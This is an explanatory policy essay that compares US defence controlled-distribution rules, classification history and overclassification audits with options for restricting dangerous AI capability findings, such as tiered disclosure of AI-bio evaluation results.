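# Controlled distribution of technical reports and its lessons for restricting dangerous AI capability findings

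## What controlled distribution is and which AI findings raise the question

Controlled distribution means limiting an unclassified report to named groups of readers. The United States government has done this for decades with technical reports it pays for, most systematically in the Department of Defense. For example, the department may want to keep a report on a weakness in a military radio off public websites, even if nothing in the report meets the legal test for secrecy. It therefore prints a label on the cover that lists who may have a copy and which office everyone else has to ask.

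Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They test whether their systems could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and the write-up can itself help a reader who wants to do either.

Whoever holds such a result can publish it, classify it, or leave it unclassified and limit its readers. Publishing makes it available to everyone. The Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on Technical Documents* (2012) allowed documents cleared for release to go even to adversary governments. Classification shuts out everyone without authorisation, which normally means a security clearance. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) described it as the most stringent control the government has. Controlled distribution lies between the two, because readers don't need a clearance but must have the right employer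 or contract.

The department also puts distribution labels on classified documents. When it declassifies a document, the label stays in force until the responsible office changes it, so a declassified report can remain closed to the public.

### Distribution statements A to F

A distribution statement is a label on a US defence technical document that specifies who may receive it. The current wording comes from a Department of Defense instruction, *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), in force since 10 January 2023.

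| Statement | Who may receive the document without asking |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone, in any country |
| B | Employees of US executive-branch departments and agencies |
| C | The same employees, plus government contractors who need the document for their contract |
| D | Defense Department staff, plus the department's own contractors and grantees who need it for that work |
| E | Defense Department military and civilian staff |
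| F | Nobody, until the office in charge of the document directs it |

The letters are not in strict order of restrictiveness. A Department of Energy civil servant can read a B document but not a D one, while an engineer working on a missile contract can read the D document but not the B.

Statements B to E have four parts in a fixed order. An invented label for a report on a flaw in a naval control system would read:

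> Distribution Statement C. Distribution authorized to U.S. Government agencies and their contractors; Vulnerability Information; 14 March 2025. Other requests for this document must be referred to the Office of Naval Research, Arlington, Virginia.

The statement lists the audience, the reason for the restriction, the date of determination and the controlling office, in that order. The date of determination is the day somebody settled on the reason (usually the date of the report), not an expiry date. The controlling office is the part of the department that sponsored the work. It chooses the statement and decides requests from anyone outside the named audience, and only a higher defence authority can overrule it.

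The reason must come from a list of fourteen categories. "Vulnerability Information" covers non-public technical detail about weak points in US critical infrastructure. The department uses "Test and Evaluation", whose name sounds closer to AI safety testing, where releasing a test result might give a manufacturer an unfair commercial advantage or disadvantage. "Critical Technology" covers some of the relevant subjects, including listed pathogens and toxins. None of the fourteen is designed for a commercial product that turns out to be dangerous when ordinary customers use it.

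A distribution statement governs secondary distribution, meaning any release by someone other than the originator or the controlling office. This includes lending a copy or letting a colleague read it. The controlling office picks the first recipients, and after that a librarian or project manager can use the statement to decide who else qualifies without asking anyone. Readers outside the government may not pass the document on unless the controlling office agrees.

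The Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), the department's central repository for research reports, keeps the permanent record of these decisions. If a report arrives there with no statement, the centre treats it as E, so a missing label restricts access. Under Statement F, the default widens access instead. If the controlling office doesn't answer a request for an F document within 30 days, other parts of the department may have the document under Statement E. To keep research moving internally, the department bars F on documents in its scientific and technical information programme, and it requires a review every five years wherever F does apply.

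Two limits on distribution statements matter for the comparison with AI. Defence officials may not use them to keep information from Congress, or from any federal, state or local agency that needs it for regulation or other official business. The instruction also doesn't authorise officials to hide unclassified evaluations of how well military equipment performs, even embarrassing ones, unless another law exempts those evaluations from release.

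### How the system grew

The modern rules came out of an alarm about Soviet collection. In May 1982 Congress received a report on a large Soviet effort to acquire Western military technology, and in September 1985 the government issued an update with far more detail. According to that update, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), Soviet collectors obtained about 100,000 documents a year, and Soviet military research projects used about a fifth of them. (A covering memorandum asked DTIC to file the update itself under Statement A.)

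Of the Western documents and hardware that the Soviets obtained and judged most significant for their military research, the report estimates that about 76% had probably already been under some Western control, whether classification, embargo or export licensing. This casts doubt on how well labels protect information, but it does not prove the controls useless. Governments try to control what matters most, so controlled items should dominate any list of the most significant losses. The report also counts more than 3,500 Soviet requests a year for specific items in the early 1980s, of which collectors satisfied roughly a third. The figures do not show how many of the other requests failed because of controls.

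In 1983, Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to withhold from the public unclassified technical data with a military or space use if exporting the data would require a licence. Without that power, a person who could not lawfully export a document might still have obtained it from the Department of Defense through a public-records request. The department put the power into practice with a directive in 1984. A companion directive that year, which the department reissued in March 1987, set out distribution statements.

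The 1987 version had a seventh label, Statement X. As reproduced in DTIC's *Distribution Statements for Use on Technical Documents*, it allowed release to federal agencies and to private individuals and firms eligible to receive export-controlled data. In 2012 the department rewrote the directive as an instruction, retired X, and moved those documents to Statement C with export control as the reason. This removed the only restricted label that gave private readers access based on their eligibility, whether or not they held a government contract. An eligible firm without a contract is not covered by Statement C and must now apply to the controlling office. An independent AI evaluator with no government work would be in the same position.

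The list of permitted reasons has also changed. It had ten entries under the 1987 directive, thirteen in 2012 (the additions included vulnerability information) and fourteen since 2023. The 2023 revision dropped two catch-alls, "Administrative or Operational Use" and "Specific Authority", which should have made restriction harder to justify. But it also added "Controlled Technical Information", a category broad enough to cover most technical data that has a military or space application and is subject to any control.

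### Why fundamental research stays open

While the department was developing its labels, scientists and officials were arguing over whether university research needed something similar. In 1982, a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, accepted that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union. But it found a strong consensus that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication.

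The panel divided university research into work that should be entirely open, which was by far the largest share, work that plainly needed classification, and a small grey area between them. A technology fell into the grey area only if it did not warrant classification and met four conditions: it was moving quickly from basic science to application; it had a direct military use, or was dual-use and involved production techniques; its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit; and the United States was the only source, or shared it only with friendly countries whose controls were as secure. Even then, the panel wanted light terms, written into the research contract. The funding agency could bar nationals of certain countries from the project. It could also have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript that the author had already sent to a publisher, but it could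 not require them. The panel also wanted the government to count how often it imposed such terms.

At first the administration seemed inclined to build on the middle category. Three months later, the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ordered a study of ways to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information, including restrictions in funding contracts, and asked for a draft presidential directive on the subject.

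The directive that President Reagan eventually issued, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of 21 September 1985, took nearly the opposite approach. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) sets the policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the agency must classify it, which left almost no grey area for such research. The agency must consider classification before it awards the grant.

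It partly survived, because the directive makes an exception for restrictions provided by statute. In Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, Lewis Branscomb, then chief scientist at IBM, welcomed the policy but noted that this exception gave agencies a subtler way around it than classification, since export-control law was one such statute and Congress was then trying to revise it. The policy has lasted nonetheless. In the 2001 *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*, Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed that it remained in effect pending a review of export controls.

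The Department of Defense normally labels the results of contracted fundamental research Statement A and exempts them from prepublication review. It makes exceptions in "rare and exceptional" cases, where the results are likely to reveal the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defence. Whether research counts as fundamental depends partly on its budget category and where it is done. Basic research qualifies anywhere, but applied research qualifies only if it is done on a university campus.

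AI testing doesn't fit this division well. Academics routinely publish AI benchmarks, which makes the work look like fundamental research. A company testing its own unreleased model is doing something much closer to product testing, but it often uses the same methods and sometimes the same questions.

### Controlled unclassified information

Distribution statements apply to defence technical documents. Other agencies had their own markings for sensitive papers, and in November 2010 President Obama signed an executive order to standardise them. The order created controlled unclassified information (CUI), the government-wide category for unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires officials to protect. Officials cannot designate a document as CUI just because they consider it sensitive.

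A defence report with a restricted distribution statement now usually carries a CUI marking too. The CUI marking governs how the holder must store, send and destroy the document, and the distribution statement governs who else may see it. A distribution statement lasts until the controlling office changes it. The CUI programme is supervised by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives. ISOO (2026) told agencies in September 2026 that they must identify a specific date or event for decontrol, the formal lifting of the restriction, with all CUI. Agencies must also have a process for challenging a marking.

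A CUI marking alone is not grounds for denying a public-records request. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for authority to withhold such information, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). Transparency advocates objected that the public would lose much of its ability to scrutinise the department.

### The parts of an AI capability finding

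A capability finding is a result showing that an AI system can, or cannot, do something dangerous. The question of restricting a test result arises when part of it would help a reader do harm. Most results, such as a model's score in a mathematics contest, would not. A single report usually contains several kinds of information with very different risks, so it is useful to identify which parts could help someone do harm.

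Suppose a company runs an uplift study, which measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a harmful task or a safer stand-in for one. The company asks one group of biology novices to plan a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help, and a second group to do the same with only a search engine. Experts then mark the plans.

The report of this study contains a capability claim, that the model makes novices better at planning the procedure, and a score, say 58% of steps correct against 31%. It describes the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and fine-tuning that the testers used to bring out the model's full ability. It may also include the test materials, which are the tasks and the experts' marking scheme. The study's files also contain the harmful output itself, the plans that the model helped to write.

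Each of these can be an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. He also named the attention hazard, in which a report draws harmful actors' attention to an option they had overlooked. A headline about a chatbot's unusual skill at planning attacks on water utilities may prompt someone to try one, even if the headline contains no technical detail.

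The claim in the invented study is mostly an attention hazard. Legislators and worried members of the public also need it more than any other part of the study, so they lose the most if it is withheld. The score makes the claim more precise, which helps a regulator judge how serious the problem is but also helps a would-be attacker choose among several models.

The elicitation method poses a more practical danger because somebody can reuse it. A prompting technique or fine-tuning recipe that unlocks a capability in one model may work on the next. But other scientists need the same details to judge whether the score means anything. Test materials look like harmless questions, but a good marking scheme for a dangerous procedure lists the steps where beginners fail and what they should have done instead. Withholding the questions also protects the test itself, because public questions can end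 up in the training data of later models, and the test then stops measuring ability. The harmful output is the easiest case, since it may amount to a set of instructions and few readers need to see it.

Negative findings raise the same problem. If the model had failed to help the novices, the company could announce that result, and the claim would reassure people, but the marking scheme would be just as sensitive. A reader who saw the elicitation method might also notice that the testers had made little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

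When only part of a report needs to be controlled, the Department of Defense already tells authors to put that part in a removable annex where possible, so that the rest can reach the widest audience.

### Who owns the finding

The defence system is difficult to apply to AI findings because of where its authority comes from. It works because the department commissions the research, and the contract obliges the contractor to protect the results and follow export rules. The controlling office has power over a document because it sponsored the work that produced it.

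Most AI capability findings have no such sponsor. A private company pays for the test, runs it on its own product and owns the result. No outside office sets a distribution statement or considers requests from readers the company has turned away. The company can publish everything, including recipes, or withhold the whole report without recording a reason or a date. NSDD-189 does not govern that choice, because it only limits how the government can treat federally funded research.

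Even within the defence system, companies can limit how the government shares their technical data. Contractors generally keep ownership of the data they develop, and the government receives a licence to use it. If a firm paid for the development itself, it may mark the data, and officials may release it only as far as the licence allows. An AI company that voluntarily gave the Pentagon a report on its model would be in a similar position. Officials would probably label the report "Proprietary Business Information", and the controlling office would have to respect the company's terms when deciding who could read it.

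The Corson panel listed export controls, patent secrecy provisions and the special regime for nuclear weapons data as government powers over private information, and it noted that the Constitution limits official restraint of scientific communication. The contract is the tool that carries over most directly from the older regime, and in AI the developer usually writes it. An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the terms of that permission can determine what the evaluator may publish. In the defence system the party paying for a report decides who reads it, but in AI that decision often belongs to the developer whose product the report might embarrass.

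## Deciding whether a finding should be restricted at all

Before anyone chooses who may read a capability finding, its holder (usually the developer) has to decide whether any of it needs restricting. The defence rules are not much help, because their fourteen permitted reasons are categories of information. An official cannot tell from a category how much harm publication would do or whether a restriction would prevent it. The Corson panel came closer to a usable test.

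### The Corson panel's four conditions

The National Academies panel wanted university research to stay unrestricted if it failed any one of four conditions. Research on monoclonal antibodies, for example, was moving fast, but the panel saw no significant military advantage in it. Aerodynamic design had clear military value, but the panel also wanted it unrestricted because the science was mature and changed slowly. Part of microelectronics was the most visible case that remained in the grey area.

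The panel wrote its conditions with Soviet intelligence collectors and American universities in mind, so they need some adaptation to apply to AI. The hypothetical uplift study of biology novices can serve as an example.

One condition for restricting a finding is that the technology is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application. Aerodynamics was freed from control because it did not meet this condition, but AI findings nearly always do, because a reader can try a published prompting technique on a public model the same afternoon.

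The technology must also have a direct military application, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. For AI, "harmful" has to replace "military". The panel worried most about recipes, the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a product. In the uplift study, the elicitation method and the experts' marking scheme are close to recipes, but the claim that the model helps novices is not. The panel also thought that people rarely pick up know-how from documents and usually have to work beside someone who has it. A model that answers a novice's questions at every step might reduce that need, and an uplift study tests whether it does.

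A finding should be restricted only if its transfer would give an adversary a significant near-term advantage. To apply this test, the developer has to name an adversary and say what it would gain from the report rather than from the model. A small group without a biologist might gain a lot from learning that a chatbot helps beginners, while a state with its own weapons laboratories would gain little. If the model is already on sale, the group already has the capability, and the report would only show that the model is worth trying and how to get the most out of it. If the model is unreleased, the report is dangerous only to the extent that its methods work on other models.

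Finally, the United States must be the only source of the information, or share it only with friendly countries whose controls are as secure. AI findings will often fail this criterion, because anyone with access to a released model can run a similar test, including people in countries with no controls. A finding about an unreleased model meets the criterion for as long as nobody else has a comparable model.

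Read literally, this condition would let a developer publish even the harmful output of a released model, since anyone could generate it again. That is too permissive, because some readers have less access to other sources than others. The Soviet Union had an intelligence service that could look for another source, but a would-be poisoner working alone may be unable to repeat a competent evaluation, even if a hundred laboratories could. For AI, it is better to ask whether the particular attacker has another source they could realistically use.

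NSDD-189 did not keep the panel's grey area. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2003), written for Congress, still described classification as the federal tool for limiting the release of fundamental research results.

### Why lists of critical technologies disappointed

A list of sensitive subjects looks easier to use than four questions that someone has to answer each time. After Congress passed an export-control law in 1979, the Department of Defense began compiling a Militarily Critical Technologies List, mainly to guide export decisions. A companion list covered technologies still in development.

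By 1982 the Corson panel thought the main list was far too long. Its National Academies report recommended removing the science behind mature technologies, components that were not sensitive in themselves, dual-use science with no bearing on production processes, and anything that would not significantly help Soviet defence in the near term.

The department did not keep the lists current. In *Defense Technologies* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged them to be of questionable value. Nine of the main list's 20 sections, including sections on weapons, communications and biological warfare, had not been updated in ten years. The target was an update every four years. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use the list.

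The problems began with how the department made the lists. Volunteer experts proposed the entries, and some working groups left each member to interpret "militarily critical" for themselves. Twenty defence offices were then supposed to check the lists. Of the 19 that GAO interviewed, eight said they lacked the expertise to do so, and five received the updates but never commented. Programme officials took no response within 30 days as agreement, and told GAO that the process was working well because reviewers seldom commented.

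Seven years later the list was in worse condition. According to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), the department had revised every section at least once, but in 2011 it cut the programme's funding from $4 million to about $1.5 million and stopped updating the list. It also took the public version off the internet. Officials reviewing exports preferred to ask their own networks of experts. The list still had some users, including officials who tracked industrial espionage, but GAO's *Critical Technologies* (2015) reported that the department had not yet finished evaluating it or the alternatives.

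Congress required a new list of critical technologies in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021) reports that some military officials had found earlier efforts to identify these technologies too broad to guide protection. The Department of Defense promised to specify which elements of a technology needed protecting. In August 2023 it was still deciding how to measure whether the protection worked.

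A list of dangerous AI subjects would have the same problems. An entry such as "biological weapons" would cover both a harmless average score and a detailed protocol, and the experts who could keep the entries current usually have other jobs. A short list could still help staff decide which results to send to someone for closer review.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The hardest of those questions is how much a reader would gain. In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tried to measure something similar. Officials feared that the number of nuclear-armed states would keep growing, and they called the next one the "Nth country". The laboratory wanted to know whether such a country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secret information.

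The National Security Archive (2025), a group that obtains and publishes declassified records, reports that the laboratory gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, in spring 1964. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield. They could read any unclassified literature and ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments, as long as the staff also relied on open information.

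Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that the physicists and the committee overseeing them communicated only in writing, because a raised eyebrow could have given away an answer. The committee also decided that support staff should never volunteer information.

The team submitted its final design in December 1966. The work had taken about three person-years, almost half of them spent on the final report and other documentation. The following April the laboratory told the physicists that, in a hypothetical test, their device would have worked, with an explosive force on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb.

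Today this would be called an uplift study with one team and no control group. It showed what three people could do with the open literature and a national laboratory's computers, but not how much each resource contributed. The participants were also unusually able. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The laboratory also left out producing nuclear material, which Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, calls the most significant barrier to getting a bomb. Many AI studies have the same kind of gap, because a good written plan does not show that a novice could carry it out.

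Under US law, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it ("born classified"), so the physicists needed security clearances for their own ideas. The experiment's existence, its use of only open sources and its success were unclassified, but almost any further detail was secret. The laboratory numbered the 109 copies of the 1969 report, and the copy that went to Congress's atomic energy committee has a cover sheet for every reader to initial and date.

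In 1995, 28 years after the laboratory wrote its summary report, the Department of Energy released a heavily cut version in response to a public-records request from the National Security Archive. The department removed the specific conclusions about whether the design was practicable, along with the whole bibliography. Every publication in the bibliography was unclassified, but the list was still sensitive because it would have shown a weapon designer which publications three successful designers had relied on. The prompts in an AI report can be sensitive for the same reason, even if each looks ordinary.

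Some of the secrecy looks excessive. The National Security Archive suspects that reviewers of the 1969 report cut material that the department had already released in the summary, and it has appealed. The Archive still accepts that design information deserves special protection.

Publishing a claim while restricting its details, as the laboratory did, is attractive for AI, but the claim alone can also be valuable to rivals. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off". The Corson panel likewise thought that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, because other governments can then invest in it with confidence. A developer that announces the first model able to do something dangerous reveals more than the laboratory did, because by the 1960s everyone already knew that nuclear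 weapons worked.

### A break-even calculation

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how long secrecy can hold against a capable team trying to defeat it, which in this case was less than three years. The panel likewise warned that leaks are inevitable and that others will eventually make the same discoveries. So restricting a finding usually only delays its spread, and the developer has to decide whether the delay is worth the drawbacks of restriction.

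An illustrative rule is to restrict while

(h − b) × T > c

Here h is the harm that publication would cause each month, b is the benefit defenders would get each month from reading the finding, T is the number of months until someone else discovers it independently, and c is the fixed cost of restricting it, such as legal review and secure storage. Harm, benefit and cost are in the same arbitrary unit.

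Suppose that h is 3, b is 1 and c is 6. Each month of restriction prevents a net harm of 2. If others will find the result in two months, restricting prevents a net harm of 4, which is less than c, so the developer should publish. If rediscovery will take twelve months, restricting prevents a net harm of 24 and is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is three months. The two-month case is realistic, since outsiders took only 63 days to reconstruct circuits that Google had withheld.

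The rule is useful mainly because people have to state a value for T to apply it. Someone who argues for restricting a result because it is dangerous has given only h. If b is as large as h, no value of T can justify restriction.

Several of the terms are hard to pin down, however. If the developer gives the finding to some defenders privately, b should count only the defenders left out, which strengthens the case for restriction. Announcing the claim may shorten T by showing rivals what to look for. An attacker may also rediscover the result long before or long after the public does. The fixed cost matters only when deciding whether to start a restriction. After that, keeping the restriction makes sense for as long as h exceeds b plus any running costs.

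The rule fails most badly when h is unknown or catastrophic. Suppose publication creates a monthly chance of a disaster that would do 100,000 units of harm. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, h is 100, and restriction is worthwhile even if it lasts only two days. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, h is 1, the same as b, and restriction is never worthwhile. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, and no uplift study is precise enough to settle the disagreement. The rule also treats an irreversible disaster as equivalent to steady minor harm with the same expected total, which many people would reject.

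One reason to restrict a finding while the estimates are this poor is that a developer can still publish it later but can't recall it once it is published. This supports a short delay to get better evidence, provided that somebody then revisits the decision.

### Why errors lean towards restriction

The government's experience suggests that often nobody challenges needless secrecy, because the people who would have used the information don't know it exists. An official who releases something dangerous, by contrast, may face criminal, civil or administrative penalties, and the damage may be visible and traceable.

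The current executive order on classification allows penalties for improper classification, and the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 lets agencies pay cash awards for accurate classification. But thirteen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, found no agency that had penalised or rewarded an employee for either reason, according to the *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), compiled by their joint council, CIGIE.

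The executive order also tells officials who are in doubt to leave information unclassified or choose a lower classification level. Mark Angelson, chair of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, said at a meeting reported by ClearanceJobs that the opposite habit, "when in doubt, classify", had left millions of documents out of the public's reach.

Officials can over-classify information without any wish to hide wrongdoing. In 2013 the Department of Defense Inspector General found some over-classification in the department but did not believe that it concealed lawbreaking or prevented embarrassment.

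An AI company has similar incentives. Outsiders will blame it if someone misuses a recipe it published, but they will rarely learn about a harmless result it withheld. Unlike the official, the company may also lose sales if it publishes a bad result about its own product.

### How much information is overclassified

The best-known estimate of overclassification comes from the deputy under secretary of defense responsible for counterintelligence and security, who told a congressional hearing in 2004 that perhaps 50% of the department's information was overclassified. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) notes that she included information classified at too high a level, such as Top Secret instead of Secret, so she did not mean that half of it should have been public.

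Auditors who read actual documents found lower rates. The table leaves out marking errors, which were far more common.

| Auditor and year | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 111 recent documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense | Questioned the classification of 29 (26%) |
| Defense inspector general, 2013 | 220 documents | 23 misclassified or over-classified (about 10%) |
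| State inspector general, 2013 | 34 documents written in 2011 | 1 over-classified (3%) |
| Agency for International Development inspector general, 2014 | 21 documents | None over-classified |
| Transportation inspector general, 2016 | Documents from two parts of the department | About 7.5% over-classified in one and 3.5% in the other |
| Energy inspector general, 2017 | 232 documents and emails | 17 with major errors, a group that includes over-classification (7%) |

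The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General (2013) found no sign of widespread misclassification at the department in a sample from fiscal year 2012, but it did find several documents with unclassified information marked as classified.

These rates probably understate the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* objected that overclassification has no accepted definition and that the Defense inspector general had therefore mostly checked procedure. An official can follow procedure perfectly and still restrict too much. More than 99% of the Department of Defense's classification decisions in fiscal years 2000 to 2004 were derivative, meaning that staff carried over an earlier decision, often by following a written guide. If the guide restricts too much, so will every decision that follows it, and an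 auditor who checks those decisions against the guide will find nothing wrong.

Copying can also spread mistakes. The one over-classified document at the State Department was a telegram whose author had reused the markings from an earlier message, though the new one contained nothing classified. Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) reports that the Defense inspector general was still warning that inaccurate or incomplete guides raised the risk of both over- and under-classification. An AI developer that writes an internal policy on sensitive results should expect its staff to copy the policy's errors.

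The samples also can't support a national estimate. GAO did not attempt a random sample of the department's classified documents because nobody knew how many there were. The government has since collected less information. FAS's *Information Security Oversight Office* lists a 2018 memorandum in which the oversight office suspended its collection of classification statistics for that fiscal year. The audits in the table tested formal classification, so they don't give a rate for distribution statements. The nearest evidence on those statements is a 2013 remark by the Defense inspector general that several inaccurate dissemination markings could needlessly restrict sharing.

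### What reform has achieved

The 2010 law required the inspectors general to audit their agencies and then follow up. CIGIE reported that training had improved, with nine of the 13 inspectors general raising concerns in 2013 about the training of staff who make derivative classification decisions, and only three in 2016. The Department of Justice cut the number of officials who could classify information in the first instance from 64 to 46. The number of inspectors general who found over-classification fell from five to three, but this is weak evidence of progress because nine inspectors general did not address the question in the second round.

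Agencies also made it easier to object. The share of the Department of Defense's classification guides that explained how to challenge a decision rose from 37.5% in 2013 to 94% by 2016. Most of the 1,988 classifiers surveyed for the second review had never challenged a classification, but 135 had, formally or informally, so some staff will object if they know how.

Overclassification was still a focus of the Public Interest Declassification Board's work in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and the current President's Management Agenda lists reducing it as a reform. The Corson panel proposed that the government regularly count its restrictions on research. An AI developer could easily do the same by publishing how many findings it withheld in a year, without describing any of them.

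### Whether rare catastrophes justify routine secrecy

Advocates of caution can accept these figures and still argue that the errors are worth it. Under the earlier assumptions, restricting a harmless finding for a year loses 18 units: 6 in fixed costs and 12 in lost benefit to defenders. Preventing a single disaster worth 100,000 units would outweigh more than 5,500 such mistakes. On this view, an error rate of 10%, or even 50%, is acceptable.

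The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only if the restrictions prevent the disaster and secrecy causes no disasters of its own. If another laboratory publishes the same result two months later, the restrictions have only postponed the disaster. The 9/11 Commission concluded that over-classification interferes with accurate and timely information sharing. Withholding an AI finding could likewise leave a hospital or a water utility unprepared for an attack that its staff might have stopped.

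The reply is therefore strongest for findings like the Nth Country design, where the possible loss is enormous, a capable team would need years to repeat the work, and few defenders need the details. It is much weaker for a prompting technique that several companies could discover within weeks and that all their safety teams need to know about.

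## Dividing a finding into parts and choosing readers for each

A single report can contain both a prompting technique that rivals will find within weeks and a marking scheme that should stay private for years. If the developer makes one decision about who can read the whole report, it has to restrict every page as tightly as the most dangerous one.

The US government has authors of classified documents put a code in front of every paragraph, such as (U) for unclassified or (S) for Secret. The cover carries the highest level found inside. An official who wants to share only the harmless paragraphs can see which ones they are. A distribution statement covers a whole document, so defence authors use removable annexes instead of paragraph codes.

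The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of what splitting is worth. Suppose publishing a study's main claim would do 0.5 units of harm a month and bring defenders 2 units of benefit, while publishing its marking scheme would do 3 units of harm and bring 0.2 units of benefit. Restricting both would prevent 3.5 units of harm and lose 2.2 units of benefit, a net gain of 1.3 a month. Restricting only the marking scheme would bring a net gain of 2.8. Splitting helps less with elicitation methods, because scientists and attackers often want the same details.

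### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a scheme of this kind for biology in March 2025. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers, each a level of disclosure tied to a defined group of readers. Under this precautionary scheme, evaluators should share information more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

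Tier 1 is for the public and has eleven items. Evaluators should publish the research question, the scientific domain, a general description of their methods, and the study's limitations. They should describe any human participants, including how much biology they know and how much they have used the AI system. If the test is a public benchmark (a standard set of questions that anyone can look up), they can publish the methods and results in full. The remaining items are the models tested, sample tasks, the analysis method, and the main findings.

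Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, other developers, important vendors and third parties that help with the exchange. It contains the full threat model (who might attack, by what route and with what help from the AI), in-depth methods, the detailed interpretation of the results, and "model enhancements", which is roughly what this field also calls elicitation. If the threat is very severe, even the trusted network should usually not see the full threat model.

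Elicitation caused the most disagreement. Many experts wanted it public, but the Frontier Model Forum did not find enough agreement to put it in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing how many hours testers spent on elicitation and the general principles they used, such as giving the model tools.

Tier 3 is private and covers specific model vulnerabilities, the data that developers used to make a model better at a biology test, and private datasets. Developers, evaluators and national security agencies may still receive a vulnerability or a private dataset if they need it to make a decision. Evaluators can share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. No other item has a time limit.

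### When the tier depends on the result

Eight of the 18 items can change tier depending on what the evaluators find. Naming the model is normally good practice, for example, but if one model turns out to be unusually helpful to a would-be poisoner, naming it would tell that person which one to use.

The guidance is hard to apply to a model that has already been released, because two passages can conflict. One recommends naming any publicly available model so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. The other tells evaluators not to publish which model has a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Evaluators could tell the developer first and name the model after the fix, but that doesn't work for an open-weight model because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

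If a company waits to see a score before deciding whether to publish it, and publishes whenever the score is harmless, readers will guess that a missing score is dangerous. The company can reduce this problem by committing in advance to publish some parts of the finding, such as the overall risk level, whatever they show.

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do something harmful. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts would make every part of a report making such an inability claim more open than usual. They reason that there is less to hide, because the evaluators have already checked that the dangerous capability is absent, and that outsiders need the details to judge whether the claim is right. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the risk level.

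A low score means there is less to hide only if the test was good. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which describes a group of biological evaluators convened by two non-profits, a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers elicited the model's abilities adequately. If either condition is not met, the model may be dangerous, and the published tasks may be just as useful to an attacker with the next model.

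The need for outside review is the stronger reason. A company gains from announcing that its model is harmless, and a small choice of method can make it look harmless. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers later required both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Outsiders could work out why the original scores matched partly because OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, which is of no use to an attacker.

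A sensible version of the argument would therefore support more openness about how hard the testers tried and how they scored the answers, but not about the task set.

### What later schemes ask of those who withhold

The industry tiers let an evaluator withhold a great deal without doing anything in return. Four later schemes ask for something.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard with 28 criteria for what a developer's public report on chemical and biological benchmarks should contain. A developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen it and supplies a statement for the report. The developer can also black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex it is. One of the standard's model examples leaves out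 about 600 words of protocol steps but includes the question's difficulty ranking, the 54th percentile.

Reed and colleagues compared the standard with three of the most detailed company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, 16 of which were at least partly met by one or more of the reports. None of the reports included a sample question, full details of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusion. All three came out after the industry body had recommended publishing a redacted sample question, so on this point the companies disclosed less than their own industry's precautionary guidance advised. The reports predate the standard and are now well over a year old.

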